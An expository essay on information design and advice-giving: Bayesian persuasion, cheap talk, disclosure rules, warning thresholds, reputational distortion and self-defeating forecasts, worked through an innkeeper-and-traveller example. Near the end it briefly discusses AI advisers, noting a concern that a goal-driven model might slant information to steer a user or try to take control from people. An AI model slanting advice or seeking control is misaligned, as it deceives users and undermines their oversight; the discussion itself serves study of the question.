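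She now crosses on 40 per cent of days, always safely, so her expected payoff is 0.4, the same as with no adviser. The horn keeps her out of every avalanche, which is worth 0.3, but it also keeps her from safe crossings worth 0.3, so she gains nothing from it overall. A horn that sounded on every avalanche day and no others would have given her an expected payoff of 0.7.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same result for a firm that decides what customers can learn from a free trial. The firm's best trial convinces some customers that the product is not for them and leaves the rest barely willing to buy, so the firm captures all the gain the customers would have had. A car salesman who tells some people not to buy may be doing the same, since his frankness makes the others trust him.

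Once the innkeeper has set the dial, he can't choose the message, so he has no control over her choice on any particular morning. But by setting the dial before anyone knew the weather, he chose how often she stays at home.

An innkeeper on the far side of the pass wants her to cross. He should not buy a horn, because she already crosses if she hears nothing. Even with an honest horn, he would lose her business on 30 per cent of days.

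### The limit on steering someone who reasons correctly

Whatever rule the adviser picks, her beliefs after the different messages must average to the belief she started with:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

This follows from the definition of probability, because the avalanche days with a horn and those without one add up to all the avalanche days.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of beliefs that average to the prior, some rule produces them. The rule's probability of sending a message in a given state is her belief in that state after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior probability of the state. For the horn, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 on avalanche days and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 on safe ones.

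The averaging rule also sets a ceiling on the share of days she stays at home. Call this share *w*. Her probability of an avalanche is at least 0.5 on each of those days, so they contribute at least 0.5*w* to the average. The average is 0.3, so *w* can't exceed 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. In general, the ceiling is her prior divided by the probability at which she changes her mind. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that an adviser with commitment does at least as well as he could under any other form of communication, so he couldn't do better by replacing the horn with a conversation.

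The trusting traveller of the previous section stayed at home on about 93 per cent of days. The innkeeper could exceed the ceiling because the traveller's beliefs didn't average to her prior. She put the chance of an avalanche at 0.63 almost every morning, though avalanches hit the pass on 30 per cent of days. If she had kept a diary of her estimates and of the avalanches, she would have seen that her estimates were too high, even without learning what the innkeeper had left out.

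When payoffs are more complicated, the innkeeper can find the best rule with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the probability she assigns to an avalanche, and the vertical axis shows his payoff, which is 1 if she stays and 0 if she crosses. His payoff is 0 until her probability reaches one half, and 1 from there on. If a rule leads her to one of two beliefs, his average payoff is the height, at her prior, of the straight line joining the points for those beliefs. He therefore wants the line that is highest at her prior.

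Drawing the highest line above every possible prior gives the graph's concave envelope, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never drops below the graph. The envelope rises in a straight line from a height of 0, where she is certain it is safe, to a height of 1, where her belief is one half, and then stays at 1. At a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, so he can keep her at home on 60% of days. His rule should produce the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping line, 0 and one half.

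The adviser gains from a rule only where the envelope lies above the graph. For the innkeeper on the far side, the graph is already at its maximum at 0.3, so no rule can help him. On a pass with a prior of 0.6, she would stay at home by default, but with the right rule he could get her across on almost 80 per cent of days.

The same method applies to advisers who care about the truth as well as their own interests. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician. She wants to set a policy at its best level, which she doesn't know. He wants a weighted average of that best level and a fixed target of his own. He should fund a study that reveals everything if the best level has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less. It doesn't matter how extreme his target is, because no study can change her estimate on average. In this example, he never gains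 from a tilted study. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if industries find tilted studies worth funding, the audience may not be fully rational, or the funders may be able to distort results afterwards. Real lobbyists' payoffs may also differ from those in the example.

### When the adviser knows each traveller's threshold

Travellers differ in how much danger they will accept. Suppose two travellers each gain 1 from a safe crossing, but in an avalanche the cautious one loses 1.5 and the bold one loses only 1/3. The cautious one stays at home if the probability of an avalanche is at least 0.40, and the bold one stays at home only if it is at least 0.75. If the innkeeper knows which of them he is dealing with, he can set a separate rule for each.

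| Traveller | Stays at home from | Best share of safe days with a warning | Days at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.40 | 9/14 | 75% |
| Original | 0.50 | 3/7 | 60% |
| Bold | 0.75 | 1/7 | 40% |

With equal numbers of cautious and bold travellers, a separate rule for each type keeps them at home on an average of 57.5 per cent of days. If the adviser can't tell the two types apart, he has to choose one setting for everybody. Setting the dial for the cautious traveller has no effect on the bold one, and the average is 37.5 per cent. Setting it for the bold traveller keeps both at home whenever the horn sounds, which is 40 per cent of days, and no other single rule does better.

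The cautious traveller does much better when the adviser doesn't know how cautious she is. Under a rule made for her, her expected payoff is 0.25, the same as with no adviser. Under the common rule, she crosses safely on 60 per cent of days and her expected payoff is 0.6. The bold traveller's expected payoff is 0.6 in both cases. So people who reason correctly about an adviser's rule still have a reason to hide how cautious they are.

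A traveller whose threshold is known can protect herself by looking at the snow. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little extra information is valuable to a judge whom the prosecutor has left exactly undecided. The original traveller is in that position when she hears the horn. If she sees unbroken snow (a ratio of 1/4), her probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and she crosses. Looking at the snow raises her expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.58, provided that cracks are equally common on safe days with and without the horn.

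The innkeeper could redesign his rule to allow for this, but he would gain little. If she looks at the snow herself and there is no horn, she stays at home on 38 per cent of days, and his best rule raises that only to about 43 per cent. When she didn't look, the horn raised the figure from zero to 60 per cent.

### Advisers who can and can't bind themselves

Some real advisers come close to being bound by a public disclosure rule fixed in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They also mention schools that publish only coarse grades, and medical journals that require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. A company that runs a public taste test comes even closer, since customers see both the test and the result.

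Kamenica notes that if the decision-maker can see which test the adviser chose, and the adviser can withhold the result but not fake it, the outcomes are the same as under full commitment, where he promises to report every result. The decision-maker treats silence as bad news for his case, so the unravelling described in the previous section has the same effect as the promise.

Now let the innkeeper sound the horn by hand. On a safe day when the dial would have left it silent, he would rather sound it, because he wants her to stay whatever the snow is doing. He therefore sounds it every day. The horn then tells her nothing, her probability stays at 0.3, and she crosses. This is cheap talk, and it takes him from 60 per cent of days to none. She expects 0.4 as before, so she has lost nothing by his becoming a liar. (If he expects to meet her again he may hold back, since false alarms would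 cost him her trust later.)

Cheap talk can still carry some information when the two sides' interests are close. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender then in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one.)

Suppose a guide knows the best time for the traveller to set out, which is equally likely to be any moment between 6:00 and 11:00. He wants her to leave 15 minutes later than that, she knows it, and each of them loses the square of the distance from the time they want. He can't simply tell her the best time. If she believed him he would add 15 minutes, so she wouldn't believe him. The most informative arrangement they can sustain has three messages:

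| What he tells her | When she leaves |
|---|---|
| Between 6:00 and 6:40 | 6:20 |
| Between 6:40 and 8:20 | 7:30 |
| Between 8:20 and 11:00 | 9:40 |

She always leaves at the middle of the range. If the best time is 6:40, he would like her to leave at 6:55, which is 35 minutes from both 6:20 and 7:30, so he has no reason to prefer either message. If the best time is any earlier, he prefers the first message, and if it is slightly later, he prefers the second. The ranges have to widen through the morning to make up for his wish to exaggerate. If he wanted her to leave at least 75 minutes late, she would believe nothing he told her. In Mezzetti's model, where the guide couldn't lie, a bias in a known direction didn't cause this harm.

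Some advisers fall between the horn and cheap talk because they can prove some claims and not others. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who privately chooses what to find out and then reports it, subject to limits on what he can misreport. If the innkeeper can prove any estimate he arrives at, he can do as well as with the horn by not learning too much. If he can't prove that the danger is worse than she already thinks, he can do no better than to learn nothing and tell her nothing.

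The traveller does best when the adviser can prove that an avalanche is certain and can prove nothing weaker. She then ignores everything short of certainty, so he has to find out the truth every day if he wants to persuade her to stay. She stays on the 30 per cent of days when he shows her proof, and her expected payoff is the full 0.7. Escudé proves more generally that such a standard is best for the receiver when there are two states and the sender always wants to push her belief in the same direction. So a listener who accepts any well-documented estimate may learn less than one who insists on conclusive proof.

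### One public test and some secret ones

An adviser may be able to commit to one test but unable to promise that he will run no others. Drug companies register some trials in advance and can run further trials after approval. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a count in which about 41 per cent of 4,209 trials due to report results did so within the one-year limit. In their model, the adviser first runs a public test. He can then run more tests in private and show only the results he likes, though he can't fake any.

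If the receiver knows how many extra tests the adviser can run, he still gets everything that full commitment would give him. He runs that many worthless tests and shows her every result, which proves that he has hidden nothing. The traveller who knew that the innkeeper had heard exactly ten reports had the same protection.

The innkeeper can do badly when the traveller doesn't know the number. One of their examples applies to the inn if the traveller has three choices. The innkeeper earns nothing if she crosses, 2 if she stays a night and 3 if she stays a week. She crosses when her probability of an avalanche is below 1/3, stays a week when it is at least 2/3, and stays one night in between. If her probability starts at 0.3, his best public test raises it to exactly 1/3 on nine days in ten, so she stays a night. On the other day it leaves her certain that the crossing is safe, so she crosses.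 He earns 1.8 on average.

But suppose half of all innkeepers can secretly run a second test that reveals for certain whether an avalanche is coming. Such an innkeeper runs it when the first test has left the traveller's probability of an avalanche at 1/3. If one is coming, he shows her the result and earns 3. Otherwise he keeps quiet and hopes for 2. A traveller who foresees this is reassured by silence, so her probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5 and she crosses. Dai and colleagues prove that in this example the sender gets less than his commitment payoff in every equilibrium. An honest innkeeper with no second test also does worse, because she can't tell him from the others.

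They call a receiver's belief "non-credible" if the sender would do better by proving that one of the states she still thinks possible is the true one. In settings where the sender always prefers higher actions and higher states make those actions more attractive to the receiver, his payoff depends on whether the best public test avoids such beliefs. If it does, he can get his commitment payoff in some equilibrium, whatever she thinks about the number of secret tests. If it doesn't, he falls short whenever she is uncertain in certain ways, for instance if she thinks many different numbers are about equally likely. When she is nearly sure of the number, he can again come close to that payoff.

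The prosecutor's best investigation meets this condition, and so does the horn with two choices. When the horn sounds she stays, which is all the innkeeper wants, and when it is silent she is certain that the pass is safe. He has nothing to gain from disclosing the results of secret tests, so he can still keep her at home on 60 per cent of days. But if she thinks he may be able to run unlimited secret tests, there is also an equilibrium in which she assumes the worst about everything he leaves unproved. His best choice is then to reveal the truth at the start, which keeps her at home on 30 per cent of days. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium they would reach.

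### Telling the decision-maker what the adviser wants

Regulators often respond to biased advice by making advisers disclose their interests. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) studies when this works. In its model, a seller first commits to a rule for disclosing evidence about how much a product is worth to a buyer. He then sees the evidence and learns how much profit he makes on the product, which the buyer doesn't know, and shows or hides the evidence as the rule requires.

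In Onuchic's worked example, a product's value to the buyer and its profit to the seller are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller shows only above-average evidence for high-profit products and only below-average evidence for low-profit ones, so he stays silent half the time. When he is silent, he might be withholding bad news about a high-profit product or good news about a low-profit one, so the buyer keeps her estimate of the value at 0.5. If his evidence is exact and her chance of buying equals her estimate, she buys high-profit products 62.5 per cent of the time and low-profit ones 37.5 per cent. Total sales are the same as if he had shown everything or nothing, but more of them are of high-profit products.

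To steer her in this way, he has to give her some real information. Once she can see the profit on each product, he can no longer use his evidence to move sales between products. He stops showing it if he profits from every sale and each further rise in her estimate adds less to her chance of buying than the one before, because he then sells most by hiding all his evidence. In that case, disclosing his profits leaves her worse informed. If each rise adds more than the one before, disclosing his profits leads him to show her everything.

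The result depends on the seller committing in advance to a rule for what he will show. If he decides after seeing the evidence, he reveals all of it once the buyer knows his motives, as the unravelling argument predicts. But Onuchic finds that, with or without commitment, disclosing the seller's motives gives him less reason to gather evidence when the buyer's chance of buying rises in a straight line with her estimate. A rule that makes an adviser more candid may therefore also leave him with less evidence to share.

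Kartal and Tremewan (2016), in *An offer you can refuse*, report that most earlier laboratory experiments found disclosing a conflict of interest useless or harmful. One explanation is that advisers exaggerate to make up for listeners discounting their advice, and listeners don't discount it enough. Another is that advisers feel freer to mislead people once they have admitted their interest. Advisers in those experiments couldn't avoid the conflict of interest, whereas Kartal and Tremewan let advisers refuse it.

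In an experiment in Vienna, an adviser knew which of two policies was correct, while the decision-maker knew only that the left-hand one had a 0.4 probability of being correct. Before giving advice, the adviser could accept a payment that obliged him to recommend the right-hand policy. The decision-maker earned 10 points for choosing the correct policy and 5 for the wrong one. Each version of the experiment had 72 participants, who played 40 rounds and swapped roles halfway.

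| Correct decisions | Payment hidden | Adviser may reveal it | Payment always revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left policy correct | 29.7% | 39.6% | 46.1% |
| Right policy correct | 79.3% | 75.7% | 75.6% |

Revealing the payment clearly helped when the adviser had a reason to mislead, and the small drop in the other row was not statistically significant. The evidence for voluntary disclosure was weaker. At the stated odds, decision-makers were right about 59 per cent of the time when the payment was hidden and 64 per cent when they always saw it. Somebody who ignored the adviser and always chose the right-hand policy would have been right 60 per cent of the time, so decision-makers did no better with hidden payments than they could have done without advice.

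The gain came partly from advisers who turned the money down to show that they were honest. When the left policy was correct, 67 per cent of advisers took the payment if the decision-maker would see it, compared with 76 per cent if she wouldn't. This difference was larger in the first half of the experiment and no longer significant in the second. Only 21 per cent of decision-makers trusted advisers who refused the payment and went against those who took it. About 59 per cent followed the recommendation either way. Advisers who took the money and had their recommendation followed were more likely to take it again.

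The size of the payment mattered too. In these sessions the adviser was offered 5 points when the left policy was correct and 2 when the right one was, so he gave up less by refusing the payment when he had nothing to hide. In other sessions Kartal and Tremewan paid 4 points in both cases, and revealing the payment then had no significant effect on decisions.

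## Deciding whether to warn

A guide who meets the traveller at the foot of the path can only tell her to turn back or greet her without warning her. She will cross unless something stops her, so if she trusts him, his choice decides whether she crosses. A warning is a message that can change what someone would do by default, and an adviser who could give one affects the outcome whether or not he does.

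If a person knows her adviser would have stopped her if the outcome were going to be bad, his silence also reassures her. In *Panics and Early Warnings*, Basak and Zhou (2025) use this effect to prevent panics, in which people rush to act although nothing is fundamentally wrong, as in a run on a sound bank. They propose an alert that promptly announces any impending disaster. Under their assumptions, people's only sensible strategy is then to wait for the alert and follow it.

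### The warning threshold

Suppose the guide cares only about how things turn out for her. Let *p* be his probability that harm will come if she takes no precaution, *L* what that harm would cost her, and *c* what the precaution would cost her. If he says nothing, her expected loss is *pL*. If he warns her and she takes a precaution that fully protects her, she loses *c* for certain. He should therefore warn her when

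*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*.

Compared with a safe crossing, the traveller loses 1 by staying at home and 2 if there is an avalanche. So the adviser should warn her when the probability of an avalanche is above one half. If she knew what he knows, she would stay at home in the same cases.

The worse the harm, the lower the probability at which he should warn her. If an avalanche would be 20 times as bad for her as a missed crossing, he should warn her whenever the probability of one is above 5 per cent. When it is only just above that, there is still an almost 95 per cent chance of no avalanche. Someone who gives good warnings about grave dangers will therefore often seem to have been wrong.

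She may also ignore him, and the warning itself may cost something, such as time or her patience. If she heeds him with probability *h* and giving the warning costs *k*, he should speak when

*h*(*pL* − *c*) > *k*.

When warning her has no downside, the chance that she will listen, *h*, doesn't affect his decision as long as it is above zero. When warning has a downside, he needs a stronger reason to warn someone who rarely listens.

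### Whose costs the adviser counts

An adviser can follow this rule exactly and still steer the traveller if he uses his own figures for *c* and *L*. Suppose a guide studies the snow each morning and arrives at one of three estimates, which average to the usual 0.3. One guide might share the traveller's view of the costs, while another counts the loss from an avalanche as twice as large as she does and so warns her whenever his estimate is above 0.25.

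| Estimated chance of an avalanche | Share of days | Guide who shares her costs | Guide who doubles the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | Says nothing | Says nothing |
| 0.4 | 20% | Says nothing | Warns |
| 0.8 | 20% | Warns | Warns |

The more cautious guide keeps her at home on 40 per cent of days, and she obeys him even if she knows how he decides. When he warns her, the chance of an avalanche is 0.4 on half of those days and 0.8 on the other half. The average is 0.6, so staying at home is her best choice. Her expected payoff is 0.48 with him, 0.52 with the guide who weighs the outcomes as she does, and 0.40 with no guide. She is right to listen to him, although on one day in five he prevents a crossing she would have chosen.

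He doesn't have to bind himself to a rule, as the innkeeper did with his horn, because on the safest days he wants her to cross too. But he has to be vague, because if he told her the chance was 0.4, she would cross.

Giving the decision-maker a probability lets her apply her own threshold, and it need not make people less likely to follow advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports on a study in *Risk Analysis* in which adding the probability of freezing to a forecast improved compliance and decision quality more than reducing false alarms did.

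The innkeeper with an empty room gains when she takes the precaution, so his warnings are as useless to her as the horn he sounded by hand. The cautious guide influences her more because on most days he wants what she wants.

Some advisers also consider the blame they would get if they gave a warning and nothing happened. *Crying wolf* (2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to think them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources. They were more reluctant when they would be the only person warning, or when there was no objective evidence of the risk.

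Blame for false alarms can raise the threshold a lot. If the adviser counts the blame for a false alarm as a loss of *b*, he warns only when *p* is above (*c* + *b*)/(*L* + *b*). With *c* at 1, *L* at 20 and *b* at 4, the threshold rises from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent, so he keeps quiet about a 15 per cent risk that he thinks she should avoid. *Crying wolf* suggests letting experts warn anonymously. That would remove the blame, but listeners could no longer check whether a particular expert had been right before.

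### How repeated warnings affect a reputation

An adviser who warns the same people many times also has to consider whether they will believe the next warning. Nautilus reported that in the town of Carnation, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else was coming.

Suppose the traveller thinks the village forecaster is either informed or guessing. An informed forecaster warns on 80 per cent of avalanche days and 20 per cent of safe ones, while a guessing one tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to warn. His reputation is the probability she gives to his being informed. She can see the pass from the village, so she always learns whether he was right. Each correct call multiplies the odds that he is informed by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

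With these numbers, his warning keeps her at home only if his reputation is at least two-thirds. If it starts at 0.80, she listens to him. One false alarm lowers it to 0.62, so she would ignore his next warning. One correct call then raises it to 0.72, so she listens again.

A forecaster who knows that people judge his warnings by what happens afterward has a reason to adjust today's message to protect his later influence. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) analyzes what he would do. In its model, a public agency privately receives early information about a recurring harmful event and issues warnings to get an uninformed stakeholder to take precautions. The agency wants the right response today, but it also wants the stakeholder to respond to later warnings. Its reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate its information is. The stakeholder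 revises this belief by comparing the warnings with what then happens, as de Véricourt explains in *Warning against a pandemic*.

The best policy in *Warning Against Recurring Risks* depends on how good the agency's reputation already is:

| Reputation | What the agency does | When it distorts more |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Downplays the threat | As its reputation improves |
| Moderate | Discloses everything it knows | Never |
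| High | Sometimes exaggerates the threat | As its reputation worsens |

The distortion therefore grows as the agency's reputation approaches the moderate range from either side. An agency recovering from a bad reputation becomes less candid before it becomes fully honest, so the public can't take an improving reputation as a sign that the agency is telling them more.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, found that a good reputation has a similar effect on a single expert. Their expert recommends a risky option only when his private evidence for it is strong enough. Under a mild condition, a better reputation never lowers this threshold and may raise it. A famous guide might therefore advise against a crossing that an unknown guide would recommend.

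Alizamir and colleagues had the World Health Organization (WHO) in mind, because it can't enforce the measures it recommends and relies on being believed. Critics accused it of exaggerating when it declared an international emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009, and of downplaying the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014. This sequence fits the model, because the criticism over H1N1 could have damaged the WHO's reputation and given it a reason to downplay the next threat.

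But there are other explanations. De Véricourt points out that the WHO may simply have misread early information, which is usually limited and ambiguous. In a March 2020 interview, *COVID-19*, he and his co-authors also discussed conflicts of interest, such as the WHO's reliance on China for funding and information at the start of the coronavirus outbreak. The model allows both exaggeration and downplaying, so a single case supports it only if somebody had measured the agency's reputation beforehand. De Véricourt thinks only careful statistical studies can settle whether the model explains what the WHO did.

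He also argues that misrepresenting a risk isn't always bad for society, because it may make an agency's warnings more effective over time. The people facing the current outbreak might disagree, because the agency would be giving up some of their safety to protect others later.

### Warnings sent to deter

A warning can also stop the listener from doing something she wants to do. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) studied hospital employees who open patients' records without a good reason. The hospital's software flags suspicious requests, for example when an employee and a patient have the same surname, but auditors have time to check only a few. The software can respond to a flagged request with a pop-up warning that the access may be investigated, and the employee then chooses whether to proceed.

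For the surname alert, Yan and colleagues assume that a snooper gains 400 if nobody checks the request and loses 2,000 if somebody does. The hospital loses 400 if it misses him and gains 100 if it catches him. If he quits, both get nothing. He therefore quits after a pop-up if the auditors check at least one in six of the requests with pop-ups.

Suppose the auditors can check a tenth of these requests. Without pop-ups, the snooper expects to gain 160, so he goes ahead, and the hospital expects to lose 350. Now suppose the hospital shows the pop-up on 60 per cent of requests and saves all its checks for those. The auditors then check one in six of the requests with pop-ups, so he quits whenever he sees one. On the other 40 per cent, he goes ahead and nobody checks. He still expects to gain 160, but the hospital's expected loss falls from 350 to 160, before counting any harm to honest users.

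Yan and colleagues prove that the best warnings never change the snooper's expected payoff and never leave the hospital worse off. With payoffs like these, if warning honest users does little harm, the hospital should never check a request it didn't warn about. A snooper could try to exploit this by quitting and asking again until no warning appears, so the hospital keeps part of its auditing budget for people who make repeated attempts.

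Unlike the guide, the hospital decides whether the bad result happens. The penalty is an incentive, and the pop-up is information about how likely the penalty is.

Honest employees see the pop-ups too. In three months of logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, users who got a warning quit without opening the record 18.6 per cent of the time, and some of them presumably needed it for their work. In the model, each honest user scared away is a loss to the hospital. If that loss is large enough, the best policy is to show no pop-ups.

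Yan and colleagues tested their method on records of about 10.75 million accesses at the medical center in 2017. With 50 checks a day and the lowest penalty for scaring off honest users, the warnings reduced the hospital's expected loss by 47 per cent. The reduction was 16 per cent with 30 checks and 77 per cent with 70. It was only 3 per cent with 30 checks when the penalty was ten times higher and more of the budget was set aside for repeated attempts. These figures assume a single, perfectly rational snooper whose payoffs were based on an expert's judgement, so they don't show how many real snoopers a pop-up would stop.

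### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

A teacher warns a student that she is going to fail an important exam. The student studies harder and passes. The warning worked, but the prediction now looks wrong, and next year's students may be less likely to believe the teacher.

The teacher could protect himself by saying, "You will fail unless you study." Her pass is consistent with that warning but doesn't confirm it, because nobody knows how she would have done without the extra work.

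If the traveller heeds the forecaster and stays at home, the avalanche still comes down on the empty pass, and she can see that he was right. The same is true of a storm that hits an evacuated town. In the student's case, however, the precaution prevents the event that would have shown whether the warning was correct. A hospital that scares off a snooper has the same problem, since someone who quits leaves no evidence of what he meant to do.

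This changes what people can learn from an adviser's record. Suppose again that the informed forecaster and the coin-tosser advise people over 100 days, 30 of which would bring harm if nobody acted, and that people heed every warning.

| | Informed, harm still visible | Informed, harm prevented | Coin-tosser, harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, then harm | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning, then no harm | 14 | 38 | 50 |
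| Silence, then harm | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Silence, then no harm | 56 | 56 | 35 |

When the harm stays visible, 24 of the informed adviser's 38 warnings turn out to be right. When precautions prevent the harm, all 38 look like false alarms and people see harm only on days when he said nothing, so someone who judged him by his warnings would conclude that he knew nothing.

An observer can still test the adviser on the days when he stays silent. Harm follows about 10 per cent of the informed adviser's silences and 30 per cent of the coin-tosser's. If she knows how often harm would occur without warnings, she can tell from this that the informed adviser knows something. But she can't tell whether he warns too often, because that depends on how many of his 38 warnings were unnecessary. The cautious guide could therefore keep doubling her losses without anyone being able to tell from his record. An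 innkeeper who successfully warned everyone every day would have no silent days to judge him by.

An agency whose reputation depends on how its warnings compare with later outbreaks also faces this difficulty. If countries respond to a warning and contain the disease, the low number of cases can make the agency seem to have exaggerated.

People who ignore a warning show what happens without the precaution, but they may differ from those who heed it. A better test is to give the warning in a random selection of similar cases. Withholding a warning is hard to justify when lives are at stake, but easier when the advice is about sorting emails.

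### Learning when information helps

In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) used comparisons of this kind to teach a computer when to give people information. For each case in their data, at least one person had decided with the information and another without it. They measured the value of information by how much it lowers people's expected error, so the value is negative if the information tends to mislead them.

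They prove that an adviser who can give information in only a limited share of cases should rank the cases by this value and choose the highest ones, but never give information where the value is negative. If the limit is 30 per cent, the threshold is the value that separates the top 30 per cent of cases from the rest, or zero if that value is negative.

The computer has to estimate these values from data, so it will sometimes choose the wrong cases. Let *e* be the typical size of its errors (the root mean square) and *s* the share of cases in which it gives information. With a threshold of *t*, its policy can increase people's expected loss, compared with never giving information, by at most

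*e*√*s* − *ts*.

If *e* is 0.1, *s* is 0.25 and *t* is zero, this comes to 0.05, or five extra mistakes per 100 decisions. The increase over the best policy is at most *e*√(*s* + *s*\*), where *s*\* is the share of cases in which the best policy would give information. If *s*\* is also 0.25, the limit is about seven extra mistakes per 100 decisions.

In recorded decisions about whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, people were right about 79 per cent of the time without help. Accuracy fell to 76 per cent when they always saw a machine-learning model's answer, but reached 81 per cent with the learned policy when help was limited to 30 per cent of cases. A simpler policy, which gave help when a case was hard for the model to classify, never did better than giving no help. People may find a case hard and still do no better with the help available.

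In two further studies with 545 participants, each person classified 20 emails or 20 noisy images. Participants could get help with at most 6 or 14 of them. The help was the model's answer for emails and a set of likely answers for images. Some participants decided when to ask for help, while the learned policy decided for the others.

| | Policy decided | Participant decided |
|---|---|---|
| Images: correct answers | 80% | 77% |
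| Images: followed the help | 91% | 93% |
| Emails: correct answers | 82% | 83% |
| Emails: followed the help | 85% | 96% |

The policy improved accuracy on images. On emails the small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but people followed the model's answer much less often when they hadn't asked for it. If everyone in the policy group had followed it whenever it appeared, their accuracy would have been 85 per cent.

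Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people may value advice less when they haven't chosen to get it, though their studies weren't designed to establish the cause. Another possible reason is that people tend to ask for help when they are unsure, whereas the policy also gives it to people who have already made up their minds.

Their theorem about the best policy holds for any non-negative measure of loss. They counted a loss when someone gave a wrong answer. An innkeeper could instead count a loss whenever the traveller crossed the pass, and the same method would then learn on which mornings to mention the snow.

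### When an AI adviser should speak up unasked

Someone who asks an AI model for advice may have overlooked something important. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a rule for these cases. It also includes draft text for the document that sets out how a model should behave. The note's author calls its conclusions very tentative.

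Under the draft, a model may raise a point the user didn't ask about, including harm or benefit to other people. The decision depends on how much is at stake and how receptive the user is likely to be. If a person of integrity would feel obliged to mention the point, that is a good reason to raise it. If the user would probably find it preachy, irrelevant or driven by an agenda, the model should hold back. When the model does raise the point, it should say openly that it isn't answering the user's question.

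In one example, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. The ideal answer recommends bills on those grounds, then separately explains that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously although it isn't a political winner. The model leaves the choice to the aide and doesn't pretend that the bill meets the senator's criteria.

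This is close to the warning rule with a penalty for speaking. The stakes correspond to *pL* − *c*, the user's receptiveness to *h*, and annoyance to *k*. To apply it, a model needs some knowledge of how the user would respond to a warning. One drawback is that a user who dislikes criticism will hear fewer warnings, even if he needs them most.

Forethought acknowledges that unrequested warnings could annoy people or seem judgemental, and that a model that isn't open about them could appear to be trying to influence the user subtly. People in the email study were less likely to follow advice they hadn't requested, which also casts doubt on how much good these warnings would do.

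A warning can encourage the behaviour it warns against. *Warning* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, explains how this can happen even when the warning contains new and useful information. The warning draws attention to a behaviour that is usually rewarding, such as texting while driving. People who learn from experience then give too little weight to the rare occasions when it ends badly.

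A more basic objection is that the model measures costs differently from the senator. She cares about passing bills and keeping her seat, and the model adds the interests of everyone a pandemic might harm. The cautious guide did something similar when he doubled the traveller's losses. Flagging the point separately helps, because the aide can see that it rests on different values and ignore it. But he still can't see which other considerations the model evaluated and left out.

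Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* considers another objection, that training AI systems to act for society's benefit might make them more likely to try to take control from people. The paper's answer is to favour virtues and rules of thumb that depend on the situation over goals that apply everywhere. A model with a habit of mentioning neglected risks would bring up the pandemic bill and return to the aide's question, while one with the goal of getting the bill passed would also have a reason to slant everything it told him about the other bills.

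## Telling people what will happen to them

An adviser can also tell people what they are going to do, and once they hear it they may do something else. A warning about the snow is different, because heeding it doesn't change the snow.

Suppose the innkeeper posts a notice each morning forecasting what share of the village's travellers will cross the pass that day. The path is narrow, and people who expect a crowd put off the trip. On days without a notice, 76 per cent of them cross. If he posts a share of *x* and everyone believes it, the share who cross is

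*R*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*.

If he posts 76 per cent, only about 34 per cent of them cross, so his forecast would have been right only if nobody had read the notice. An announced forecast is correct only where *R*(*x*) = *x*. Here that means 0.8 − 0.6*x* = *x*, so *x* is 0.5, and the only correct forecast he can post is 50 per cent.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give traffic forecasts as an example of self-defeating predictions, since drivers who hear that a road is quiet switch to it and fill it up. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a video site prominently displays the videos its model predicts a visitor will like, the visitor becomes more likely to watch them.

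### Why a correct forecast usually exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts would always be invalid, because people would react to them. The innkeeper faces the same problem. After posting 0.76 and seeing 0.34 of the travellers cross, he might post 0.34, but then 0.59 would cross. If he posted 0.59, the figure would be 0.44. Each corrected forecast would be wrong because the travellers would react to it too. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani later described this regress in *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, who they thought had misunderstood their answer to it.

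Grunberg and Modigliani gave that answer for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Herbert Simon gave it the same year for election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome has to stay within fixed limits and *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

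For a share between 0 and 1, the proof is short. *R*(0) can't be below 0, so *R*(*x*) − *x* is zero or positive when *x* is 0. *R*(1) can't be above 1, so the difference is zero or negative when *x* is 1. The difference doesn't jump as *x* rises from 0 to 1, so *R*(*x*) must equal *x* somewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this by noting that nobody can draw an unbroken pencil line from the left side of a square to the right side without touching the diagonal.

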